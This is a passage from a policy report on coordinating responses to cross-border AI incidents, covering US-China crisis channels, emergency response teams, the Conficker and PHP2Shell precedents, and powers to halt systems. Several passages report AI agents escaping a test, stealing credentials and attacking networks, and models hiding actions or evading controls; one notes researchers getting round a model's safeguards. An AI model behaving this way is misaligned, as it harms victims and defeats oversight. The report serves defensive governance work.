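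Some of this silence was clearly deliberate, and better equipment would not have prevented it. Refusing a call is an easy way to show anger, and Chinese leaders may also want to agree on a position before anyone speaks for them.

The United States and Russia have had more success with their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed to set up in 1987. Duty officers in the two capitals exchange written messages at any hour, mostly routine notices about missiles. Under the New START arms treaty, the two sides sent more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, but said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, and on 31 October 2016 the Obama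 administration used them to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election.

That warning arrived, though it is hard to say what it achieved. A written message can get through even if no minister is willing to pick up the telephone, and officers who handle six notices a day know what to do with an unusual one. A treaty also obliged Russia to send most of the notices. China has no such obligation to the United States, but it sometimes gives warning voluntarily. In September 2024 it told the United States in advance that it would test an intercontinental missile over the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed this as a step in the right direction.

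The closest Chinese-American equivalent is a series of talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, in which officers from both sides review recent encounters between their ships and aircraft and discuss how to avoid collisions. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the second IAPS proposal, treats such talks as evidence that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The record only partly supports this. China also cancelled the MMCA talks in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. Their return is encouraging, but an AI incident during those 20 months would have needed a response before the talks resumed.

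### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The negotiations over an AI channel grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two governments had last formally discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the US government issued no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead described a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

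On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The Americans excluded chip export controls from the talks, although China had long wanted to reopen that subject. China's account of the meeting did not address the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

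President Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. But late that night the Trump administration published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026). It announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

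China's list of eight outcomes also included the dialogue and the channel, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications. Kelly and colleagues were still right that there was no formal agreement in the sense of a treaty. Bessent had described the channel from the start as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty.

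American officials continued to describe the channel as not yet established. A week after the summit, the United States was about to propose an emergency notification system, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their models. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the fullest account of the speech. Xinhua's report on it, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the dialogue but not the channel.

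Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Neither Xiong nor AsiaOne mentions the incident channel or the round of AI talks due that month. The presidents are to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

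| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI | Both governments have announced it |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments said in September that they had agreed to set one up; on 10 November Bessent still spoke of it as a plan |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent says both sides expect it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent says the presidents agreed on it; the Chinese account contains only Xi's general call for human control |
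| Which incidents count, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert | No public answer by mid-November |

The last row matters most in an emergency. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would answer the line. The two presidents have agreed in principle to a channel, but neither government has announced that one is working.

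On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines with China on AI and asked developers in both countries to let independent testers examine their models before release (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She probably would not have called for hotlines if the September announcement had already produced a reliable one. It is unclear from the plural "hotlines" whether Britain wants its own.

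### A channel for warnings only

Elmgren and Koh's proposal, written soon after the May summit, offers answers to several questions that the governments left open in September. The channel would be voluntary and would carry only factual, technical information. An incident would qualify if an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangered life or property and called for an urgent, large-scale response. Examples include a runaway system, the theft of model weights by criminals, and unintended damage in another country. Slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable, would not qualify.

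The State Department would run the American side, since it already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would supply the technical knowledge. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because they expect military offices to be more exposed to political quarrels.

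The proposal has three tiers, which determine when and how officials use the channel. It draws on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, but replaces "reporting" with "notification" because a report sounds like a legal duty. For example, officials might exchange test messages and known software flaws every week, send a notification when a developer loses a model's weights, and put engineers in direct contact during an attack. The weekly exchange would give duty officers the kind of practice that has kept the nuclear centres working.

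Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, makes the best case for such a mechanism. He told Lim and Kok that the two governments need not trust each other, only acknowledge that they are vulnerable to the same dangers. There is some evidence that they do. Elmgren and Koh report that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed experts in both countries, and China's national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. China has demanded concessions for joining earlier arrangements, but it has less reason to do so if both sides want this mechanism for their own protection.

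Elmgren and Koh would use other channels for clearly hostile incidents that one state attributes to the other, which seems mistaken. In the example of the Chinese bank, on the first day Beijing might blame Washington for the attack and stop using the channel just when an American explanation would be most valuable. It would be better to keep accusations out of the channel but allow factual messages about any incident, whoever the recipient thinks is behind it.

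### A standing dialogue

The second IAPS proposal is broader. Under the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID), officials would meet regularly to do four things:

- agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's rules;
- establish procedures for notification;
- review incidents afterwards.

A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, as in the MMCA, and the two governments would phase in the arrangement. Godek and Elmgren want the subgroups to include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives, on both the military and civilian sides. For incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous drone straying too close to a ship, they would adapt existing defence channels.

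After an incident like the one in July, the reviews would let officials go over which messages arrived late and which the recipient misunderstood, as naval officers do after a near collision. A warning line alone doesn't provide this. Agreed definitions would also help, because "loss of control" may mean different things to an American engineer and a Chinese regulator.

But a large forum takes longer to set up than a warning line, which needs two offices, a form and a list of telephone numbers. A large forum also has more meetings that a government can cancel in protest. Elmgren and Koh suggest placing the line within the dialogue or alongside it. Alongside seems much safer after the cancellations of 2022, because the line could stay open when the meetings stop.

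### False warnings and convenient accidents

A government could invent an incident to make its rival shut down a data centre or reveal which of its systems are vulnerable. The recipient can protect itself by taking only low-effort, reversible steps until it finds matching traces in its own systems. For example, searching logs for a server name takes little time and reveals nothing if the recipient keeps the result to itself. An ally should report back even if it finds nothing, but a rival should only have to confirm that the message arrived, since a detailed answer would reveal its weak points.

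A false excuse is harder to deal with. A state could attack a foreign power grid with AI agents and then warn that they had escaped from a test. The recipient can check whether the agents stop when the sender says they will, whether they also damaged systems in the sender's own country, and whether an intelligence service would choose the same targets. In the July incident, the agents attacked their own developer's network, which would have made an American explanation more believable. None of these signs is conclusive, because a careful attacker could fake them.

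Passing off a cyber attack as an accident has drawbacks for the attacker. States usually deny any connection with their cyber attacks, but a warning admits that the system came from the sender's territory. The victim can then demand logs and compensation, and will be slower to believe the next claim of an accident. States can also claim an accident without a warning channel, so setting one up does not add much to this danger.

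### When the line goes silent

When China suspended military talks in August 2022, it also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against drug trafficking, both largely civilian matters. This gives little support to the expectation that civilian offices would be safer from political quarrels. Elmgren and Koh themselves concede that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks.

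Sending specific technical warnings may better protect the channel from political disputes. A Chinese leader can refuse a call from the American president to make a point and lose little by it, but forbidding a duty officer to read a list of server names that are attacking Chinese banks would mainly harm the banks. The channel should therefore carry written messages and confirm receipt automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether to answer. The two governments could also declare beforehand that technical warnings will continue whatever happens to their other talks. This promise would not be binding, but breaking it would be more embarrassing than ignoring a call.

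This protects only the government that receives a warning. During a crisis over Taiwan, officials in either capital might decide to withhold one, and a voluntary channel can't require them to send it. Companies and technical teams that know each other may still pass on the traces, if their governments let them.

### Who would answer, and what they would know

Asia Society lists nine bodies or groups in each country that have a part in AI policy, and no single one clearly leads in either country. Bessent has run the American negotiations, but the Treasury has not traditionally handled AI and he has few staff for this work. CAISI has the expertise but no authority to give orders, and in April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days. China's foreign ministry has the diplomats, while the Cyberspace Administration regulates the companies and the security ministries have their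 own interests.

The Geneva talks of 2024 did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the talks being run by generalist diplomats and White House staff, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over the models. The new president's wish to break with his predecessor may have mattered as much. Either way, an office with permanent staff is more likely to last than a delegation. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has lasted through several presidencies.

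For a first warning, each side needs one phone number that someone always answers and a duty officer who may forward a message to all the relevant agencies without asking permission. Which agency leads is less important at this stage. Once the agencies have the message, they can discuss the response while engineers search the logs.

A more serious problem is that the duty officer may have nothing to send. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal lacks a role for the private sector, which usually learns of an incident first. Without a clear federal duty to report, the State Department could learn about a runaway system from the news. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but argue that waiting for it to mature could take too long. That seems right, because a government that has promised to warn its rival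 also has a reason to make its own companies report.

### Countries left off the line

Two governments can agree on a direct line faster than twenty can, but a line between two governments would not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the leading AI powers should not set the rules alone and that developing countries need a part in making them, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*. In an emergency, the danger is that Washington and Beijing will settle an incident between themselves while the same agents are still active elsewhere, for example in a Brazilian hospital.

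The two governments could reduce this danger by promising to pass each warning, without the sensitive details, to any country whose systems appear in the traces. They would not have to negotiate with those countries first, and the promise would fit Elmgren and Koh's proposal, which would let the channel admit others later. But both governments would have to agree on which details are sensitive, and either could use that question as an excuse for delay.

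Third countries could also relay warnings if the direct line between Washington and Beijing fails. Britain and China already have their own dialogue on AI, which a senior arms control official from the Chinese foreign ministry has co-chaired, so a British hotline could build on existing contacts. But Beijing might suspect Britain, a close American ally, of simply repeating American claims. Singapore is on good terms with both powers and might be a more acceptable relay, if both were willing to let it read their warnings.

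## Coordinate the technical work through emergency teams

A warning from an ally or a rival does little good until engineers search their logs, block the attacker's traffic and repair whatever let the attacker in. In ordinary computer attacks, computer emergency teams, also called computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), do much of this work. They have cooperated across borders for more than three decades, mostly without a treaty and without waiting for the UN. Governments could use the same teams and practices in an AI incident, although both were designed for faulty software and suit a misbehaving model less well.

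### From the Morris worm to FIRST

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It disabled perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Experts at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but they had trouble telling anyone because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried their email. Later that month the US Defense Department's research agency set up the first computer emergency team, a permanent coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

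Other organisations set up their own teams. Another worm, in October 1989, showed that the teams had no agreed way of working together, and in 1990 they founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. It now has more than 800 members in over 100 countries, including national teams and teams from banks, universities and software companies.

FIRST mainly vets teams, and it doesn't give orders or handle incidents itself. A team that wants to join needs two existing members as sponsors, and a sponsor visits to see how the team works and how it protects confidential reports. If a Brazilian member sends a list of stolen credentials to a Japanese member it has never dealt with, the Japanese team therefore has some reason to believe the list, and the Brazilian team can have some confidence that it will stay confidential.

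No government has a veto in FIRST, but politics can still interrupt its work. In 2019 it suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export restrictions, which bind FIRST because it is incorporated in the United States. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended all Russian and Belarusian teams. Suspended teams can still phone people they know elsewhere, so an AI network would be wise to keep contact details for rival countries' teams, whether or not those teams are members.

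### Who may pass a message on

Emergency teams mark their messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how widely the recipient may share a message. FIRST maintains the standard. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Label | Who may see the message | Possible use in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The method by which agents escaped from a test |
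| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Names of customers whose credentials the agents stole |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | Server names that a cloud company's customers should look for |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | A description of the agents' usual behaviour |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to replace passwords |

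The labels are not legally binding, but others will stop sending useful information to a team that ignores them, which is a fairly strong deterrent among people who deal with one another every week. Excessive caution is a more common problem. If a developer marks a list of server names red and sends it to a cloud company's lawyer, the lawyer may not forward it to the engineers on night duty.

The teams also rely on *coordinated disclosure*, an agreed procedure for handling a newly found software flaw. The finder reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a repair, called a patch, and the two agree on a publication date, often within 90 days. Companies that distribute the software may receive the patch early under an *embargo*, a promise to release nothing before that date. The embargo is needed because anyone can find the flaw by comparing the patched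 version with the old one. A distributor that publishes early protects its own customers but puts everyone else's in more danger.

### Europe's two levels

European Union law divides this kind of cooperation between two networks. The CSIRTs Network, created by a 2016 directive, connects the member states' emergency teams and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions. Its members exchange technical traces and help one another with repairs. EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, connects officials from national crisis authorities. It began informally in 2020 and has had a legal basis since January 2023. It deals with *large-scale incidents*, which overwhelm one member state or significantly affect at least two.

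Suppose AI agents attacked payment companies in Spain and Poland on the same day. Engineers in the CSIRTs Network would compare server names and establish that both countries were facing the same agents. Officials in EU-CyCLONe would work out how many people might not receive their wages, what to tell the public, and which decisions ministers had to make. Neither network can give companies orders.

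The division keeps ministers from interrupting the engineers for news, but it also makes officials depend on a summary, which may leave out the engineers' doubts. For AI incidents, both levels would need somebody who understands the model. The EU's AI Office, which receives developers' reports, belongs to neither network. But it is part of the European Commission, which participates in both, at least as an observer, so it could presumably attend through the Commission.

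### Blocking 50,000 names a day

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, led to one of the best-documented cases of emergency cooperation without a treaty. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but millions of people had not installed the patch. Some estimates put the peak at 15 million infected computers (Schwartz, 2011, *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*). These computers formed a *botnet*, a large set of machines that a criminal can control remotely.

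Most botnets of the time received commands from a fixed server, which the police could seize. Computers infected with Conficker instead used the date to calculate a new list of 250 meaningless domain names every day and tried to contact them. The worm's author knew the formula and could register one name in advance and put instructions there. But researchers who had analyzed the worm's code could calculate the same lists, and if they registered or blocked all 250 names first, the author had nowhere to put the instructions.

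At first, researchers bought the names themselves, one of them with his own credit card. On 12 February 2009, 84 days after the worm appeared, Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest and announced an alliance that became the Conficker Working Group. Its members included security companies, universities, ICANN (the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system) and several registries, the organisations that manage all the names under an ending such as .com. The registry for China's .cn also joined. Schwartz counts 15 people in the group, though many more helped.

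The author adapted within weeks. Researchers analysed a new version in March and found that from 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than a hundred top-level domains. Most of these were country-code domains, whose registries ranged from companies to universities and ministries. The group had about four weeks to find someone responsible at each registry and persuade them to block names that nobody had yet tried to buy.

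It could not leave many gaps. Each infected computer tried 500 of the 50,000 names, so if the author obtained just one name, about 1 per cent of the computers would find it that day. With one name every day, the author would reach half of them in about ten weeks. There was also a risk of blocking legitimate sites, because the formula sometimes produced a name that already belonged to someone. One of the older version's names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines.

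The US Department of Homeland Security paid for a study of what followed, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The consultants interviewed members of the working group, but their conclusions are not necessarily the group's, according to the announcement, *The Conficker Working Group Lessons Learned Document*. The working group's greatest success was keeping Conficker's author from taking control of the botnet. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reports that nearly everyone interviewed agreed that this part had worked.

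That verdict is slightly generous, because computers with the March version could also pass instructions directly to one another, without any domain name. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that a further version became active on infected machines in April and removed itself from 3 May onwards. That version also delivered a spam program to some of them. Conficker's author could therefore still reach part of the botnet. Blocking the domain names probably kept the rest out of reach, though nobody knows what the author would have done with it.

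The greatest failure was that the infected computers stayed infected. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reports that millions still had the worm almost two years later. About 400,000 still had it in 2015. A registry can block a domain name without asking the owners of infected computers, but cleaning the computers requires each owner to act, and many did not know their computers were infected. The group also failed to establish who was behind the worm, which iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists as another key failure.

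Governments played a minor part. Members told the Rendon Group that American officials had contributed very little, and that information mostly flowed from the group to the government. This criticism is more credible because a government department paid for the report. Governments could still do things the volunteers could not, such as arrest people, although no court has convicted anyone of writing Conficker. The volunteers did not need government help to block the domain names, because the registries already had the technical power to do it.

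Much of the work was finding that power and getting permission to use it. ICANN's review describes trust as critical to the cooperation between security experts and registries. But some registries' contracts still restricted what they could do with unsold names. ICANN later introduced a fast procedure for granting registries contract waivers during a security emergency. Compute providers could write a similar exception into their customer contracts before an AI incident.

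### PHP2Shell

The latest test of these methods came in October 2026 and involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by some 70 per cent of websites. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Researchers had found them with the help of AI, and defenders expected attackers to use AI too, but this was not in itself a severe AI incident because no AI system had caused harm.

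| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security company Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying flaw |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' catalogue numbers start to circulate online |
| 20 October, evening | CERT-EU publishes a warning |
| 21 October, early | Chainguard, a software distributor, releases the patch ahead of the others |
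| 21 October, about 13:30 UTC | PHP's developers release the patch to everyone |
| 26 October | Attack traffic reaches its highest level so far |
| By 19 November | PHP's developers patch seven more critical flaws |

PHP's developers had seen signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, every repair had drawbacks, and the security team decided by consensus, so the work stalled for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a structural failure. Calif ended the argument by demonstrating a working attack. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaw, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026).

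Calif and OpenAI reported the flaw on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. If three defenders could find it within two weeks, an attacker with a similar model might have found it too. An embargo is only useful while attackers do not know about the flaw, and AI probably shortens that period. The patch came 71 days after the first report.

Much of that time went on coordination, because PHP's developers publish source code and other organisations turn it into the software people install. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, describes how PHP's developers prepared the patch with distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, while firewall companies such as Cloudflare wrote rules to block attacks on sites that would be slow to install it. PHP's developers did not have contacts at all the large cloud companies, so OpenAI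 and Wiz approached the others. OpenAI could help coordinate the response to flaws in another organisation's software mainly because it had these contacts.

The embargo held until the day before publication. Then the catalogue numbers leaked, and Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the video revealed further details and that copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. The developers moved publication forward by a day but could not release the patch immediately because distributors were still packaging it. More than six hours before they were ready, Chainguard published its own patched version, which any attacker could study.

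Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, argued that reports of attacks justified breaking the embargo. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports do not hold up. Lorenc had some basis for his argument, as *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) confirms that Amazon saw an attempted attack on 17 October. But an attempt need not succeed, and the PHP Foundation had checked several of the programs circulating on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. A distributor that believes an embargo has become dangerous should ask the others to move the date, and six hours is enough time to do so.

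Governments and companies had to act before they knew the details. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting their public applications until a fix was available. *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026) reports that America's National Security Agency also urged operators to take unpatched systems offline. On 21 October the Netherlands switched off several government sites, including DigiD, which citizens use to log in to public services. The European Patent Office and the Finnish Food Authority also closed services. According to InfoQ, many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP.

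The CSIRTs Network joined the Commission, CERT-EU, Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency in a statement on the flaws. EconoTimes did not name EU-CyCLONe among them. With government services offline in at least two member states, involving it would have been reasonable, if only to decide which services should close.

The feared mass break-ins had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a Dutch laboratory's decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempted break-ins from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Another researcher's decoys recorded 35 successful break-ins, but he had set them up to be easy targets. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October but withdrew the claim two days later.

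Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, raises the possibility that the precautions were excessive, while Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking. The low number of known victims fits both views, since either the patches and firewall rules or the difficulty of the attack could explain it. The security company Trail of Bits has since built an attack that its chief executive says works reliably on ordinary servers, which supports Whittaker's view. Switching off a website for a day was probably a sensible precaution, although it is a serious burden for someone who needs DigiD that day.

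The repair is also incomplete. According to Greig, at least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses that visibly run PHP (about 15 per cent) reported versions that PHP's developers no longer support. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of the seven flaws patched in November was a gap in the October repair. As with Conficker, a small group could coordinate the defence but not make every owner install the patches.

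AI also adds to the teams' workload. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws, according to the PHP Foundation. It also spent time on over 100 reports of flaws that were not real, had already been reported, or could not be reproduced. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. During an AI incident, thousands of people will ask chatbots whether the agents have attacked them, and many will forward the answer to an emergency team. The teams will need their own AI tools to sort these messages.

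### What exists for AI

The United States has begun to connect AI developers with the organisations that would have to defend themselves. In mid-July 2026, just before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, the White House announced a coordination group for leading AI developers and providers of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. Members share information about software flaws that AI systems have found and coordinate the response, so that companies do not repair the same flaw separately. The group includes developers of open models, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), though the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not name them.

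The group is meant for problems like PHP2Shell. It would be less useful against a runaway agent, because it deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, not the behaviour of the AI. Still, it brings the right people together. A hospital's security chief who has spoken to OpenAI's security desk about a software flaw in August will reach that desk faster in an emergency in December.

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published its voluntary AI playbook in January 2025, after two exercises with companies and foreign partners. It explains what a company should send, which protections apply to the information, and what the agency will do with it. The last point is valuable because a company is more likely to report a problem if it knows who will read the report. But because the playbook deals with cybersecurity, it would clearly cover the theft of a model's weights, and less clearly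 a model that misuses access its owner gave it.

Outside the United States, the nearest equivalent is the network of AI security institutes. Ten members founded it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have jointly tested models, including AI agents, and compared their methods, but the network has no public emergency line.

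### Testers on night duty

An institute that has tested a model knows things about it that an emergency team does not. It may have seen the model hide its actions or look for credentials, and its staff can judge from a transcript whether the model was confused or deliberately evading its controls. It usually also has a working relationship with the developer.

Emergency work requires, most of all, a duty desk staffed around the clock and people who are used to acting on incomplete evidence, whereas testers can take weeks over a result and repeat the experiment if it looks odd. Institutes are also poorly connected to victims. In the Medicare case, Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived.

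Turning the institutes into emergency teams would take years and might damage their main work. Companies let the institutes test unreleased models partly because the institutes are not the police, and might share less with an office that could investigate them. A more practical arrangement would leave the duty desk with the national emergency team and have the institute keep two or three specialists on call. The emergency team would collect logs and warn potential victims. The specialists would explain the model's behaviour, suggest what to look for, and check whether other companies' models behave the same way.

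The network could prepare for this cheaply. Its members could agree on a secure message channel, exchange phone numbers for their on-call specialists, and write a short sheet on each major model that lists its known harmful behaviours and the measures that have stopped them in tests. Most of the sheet would be marked at least TLP:AMBER, because it would also help anyone who wanted to provoke those behaviours. China's experts could receive an edited version through their own emergency team.

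### Where the analogy fails

Software flaws and model behaviour need different remedies. The PHP patch changed particular lines of code, and anyone could test whether the attack still worked. When a model steals credentials, there is no line of code to correct. The developer can block certain requests, take away the model's tools, return to an earlier version or retrain it, but cannot be sure that the behaviour won't come back in a slightly different situation. The developer may only be able to tell an emergency team that the behaviour has not happened again in tests.

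AI is easier to fix in one respect when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can change it for every user at once. PHP's developers had to wait for the owners of millions of servers to update. With an open-weight model, there is no reliable patch, and nobody can make users install a safer version.

Expertise is also much scarcer. PHP's source code is public, so Calif, OpenAI and Wiz could examine it independently. The most capable models are secret, and few people outside the developer have studied how a particular one behaves with its safeguards removed. After the July attack, OpenAI had to invite METR and Redwood Research in before any outsider could read its agents' transcripts. During an incident, responders may therefore have to rely on the developer for answers, even though it has the most to lose from them. Developers could reduce this problem by clearing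 a few outside specialists and signing confidentiality agreements with them in advance.

Speed is the hardest difference to overcome. The Conficker group had about four weeks to prepare for 1 April, and even the rushed final stage of PHP2Shell lasted 22 hours from leak to patch. The July agents averaged about 320 actions an hour on their busiest day at Hugging Face, so they would have taken hundreds more actions while responders spent an hour arranging a conference call.

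Some defensive measures will therefore have to start without a meeting. Security teams already exchange server names and addresses in standard formats that a firewall can load automatically. Vetted companies could also agree that a warning from one of them triggers mild measures at the others, such as suspending a new account or cutting one rented machine's outgoing connections for an hour, until a person has checked the evidence. An attacker could abuse this by planting false traces that lead to a hospital's machines. The companies would need to exempt essential services, where a mistake matters most, from automatic blocking and have someone telephone them instead, although this would be slower.

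## Establish who may order a halt

Engineers can ask a developer or a data centre to stop a dangerous system, but the company may refuse, or hesitate because it does not know who will pay if the request proves mistaken. An order from a government with the authority to issue it removes most of that hesitation. As of early December 2026, few governments have a power designed for such an emergency, and the powers they do have mostly apply only within their own borders.

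### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission has the most specific power. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A developer that disobeys can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The procedure suits a dispute that lasts months. Before acting, the Commission can demand documents, test the model and open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers to make changes. The developer normally has at least ten working days to reply, although the Commission can skip this step in an urgent case. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably could not have ordered OpenAI to end its July test, which involved an unreleased model. Article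 93 also does not cover a data centre where a thief is running a stolen copy, so a member state would have to use its own police and courts to shut that copy down.

Britain has no law written specifically for halting AI, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the measure must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers have never used this power, even during the coronavirus pandemic.

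The Act covers only emergencies that threaten serious damage in the United Kingdom, which leaves a gap for incidents that cross borders. Ministers could order the operator of a data centre in Slough to disconnect agents that were attacking British hospitals. If the agents were attacking only Brazilian hospitals, ministers probably could not use the Act and would have to find grounds in criminal law or ask the operator to cooperate.

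Chinese officials have wider powers. With the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, they can restrict network communications in a particular area when a major security incident requires it. The 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service that breaks the law and does not correct the problem. Those rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, but this probably matters little in practice, because a Chinese company would be unwise to ignore an instruction from the security ministries. A foreign government can therefore assume that Beijing is able to stop a system in China, but it cannot be sure that Beijing would be willing to.

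### American powers that fit badly

The United States has the most computing power to switch off and no law made for the purpose. Several older laws might serve.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block transactions after declaring a national emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad and a foreign interest must be involved. The law would be well suited to stopping a foreign criminal who rents American chips to run a stolen model, but not to stopping OpenAI's own agents. It also protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a developer might argue that this exception covers a model's answers. The same exception helped TikTok's defenders block a ban in court in 2020.

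The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials and services as the national defence requires and order companies to fill the government's orders first. It is meant to get things made, such as ventilators in 2020, and using it to order a company not to run an AI system would stretch that purpose. The Communications Act lets the President close wire communication facilities, but only during a war or the threat of one.

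Export controls have come closest to working, more or less by accident. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

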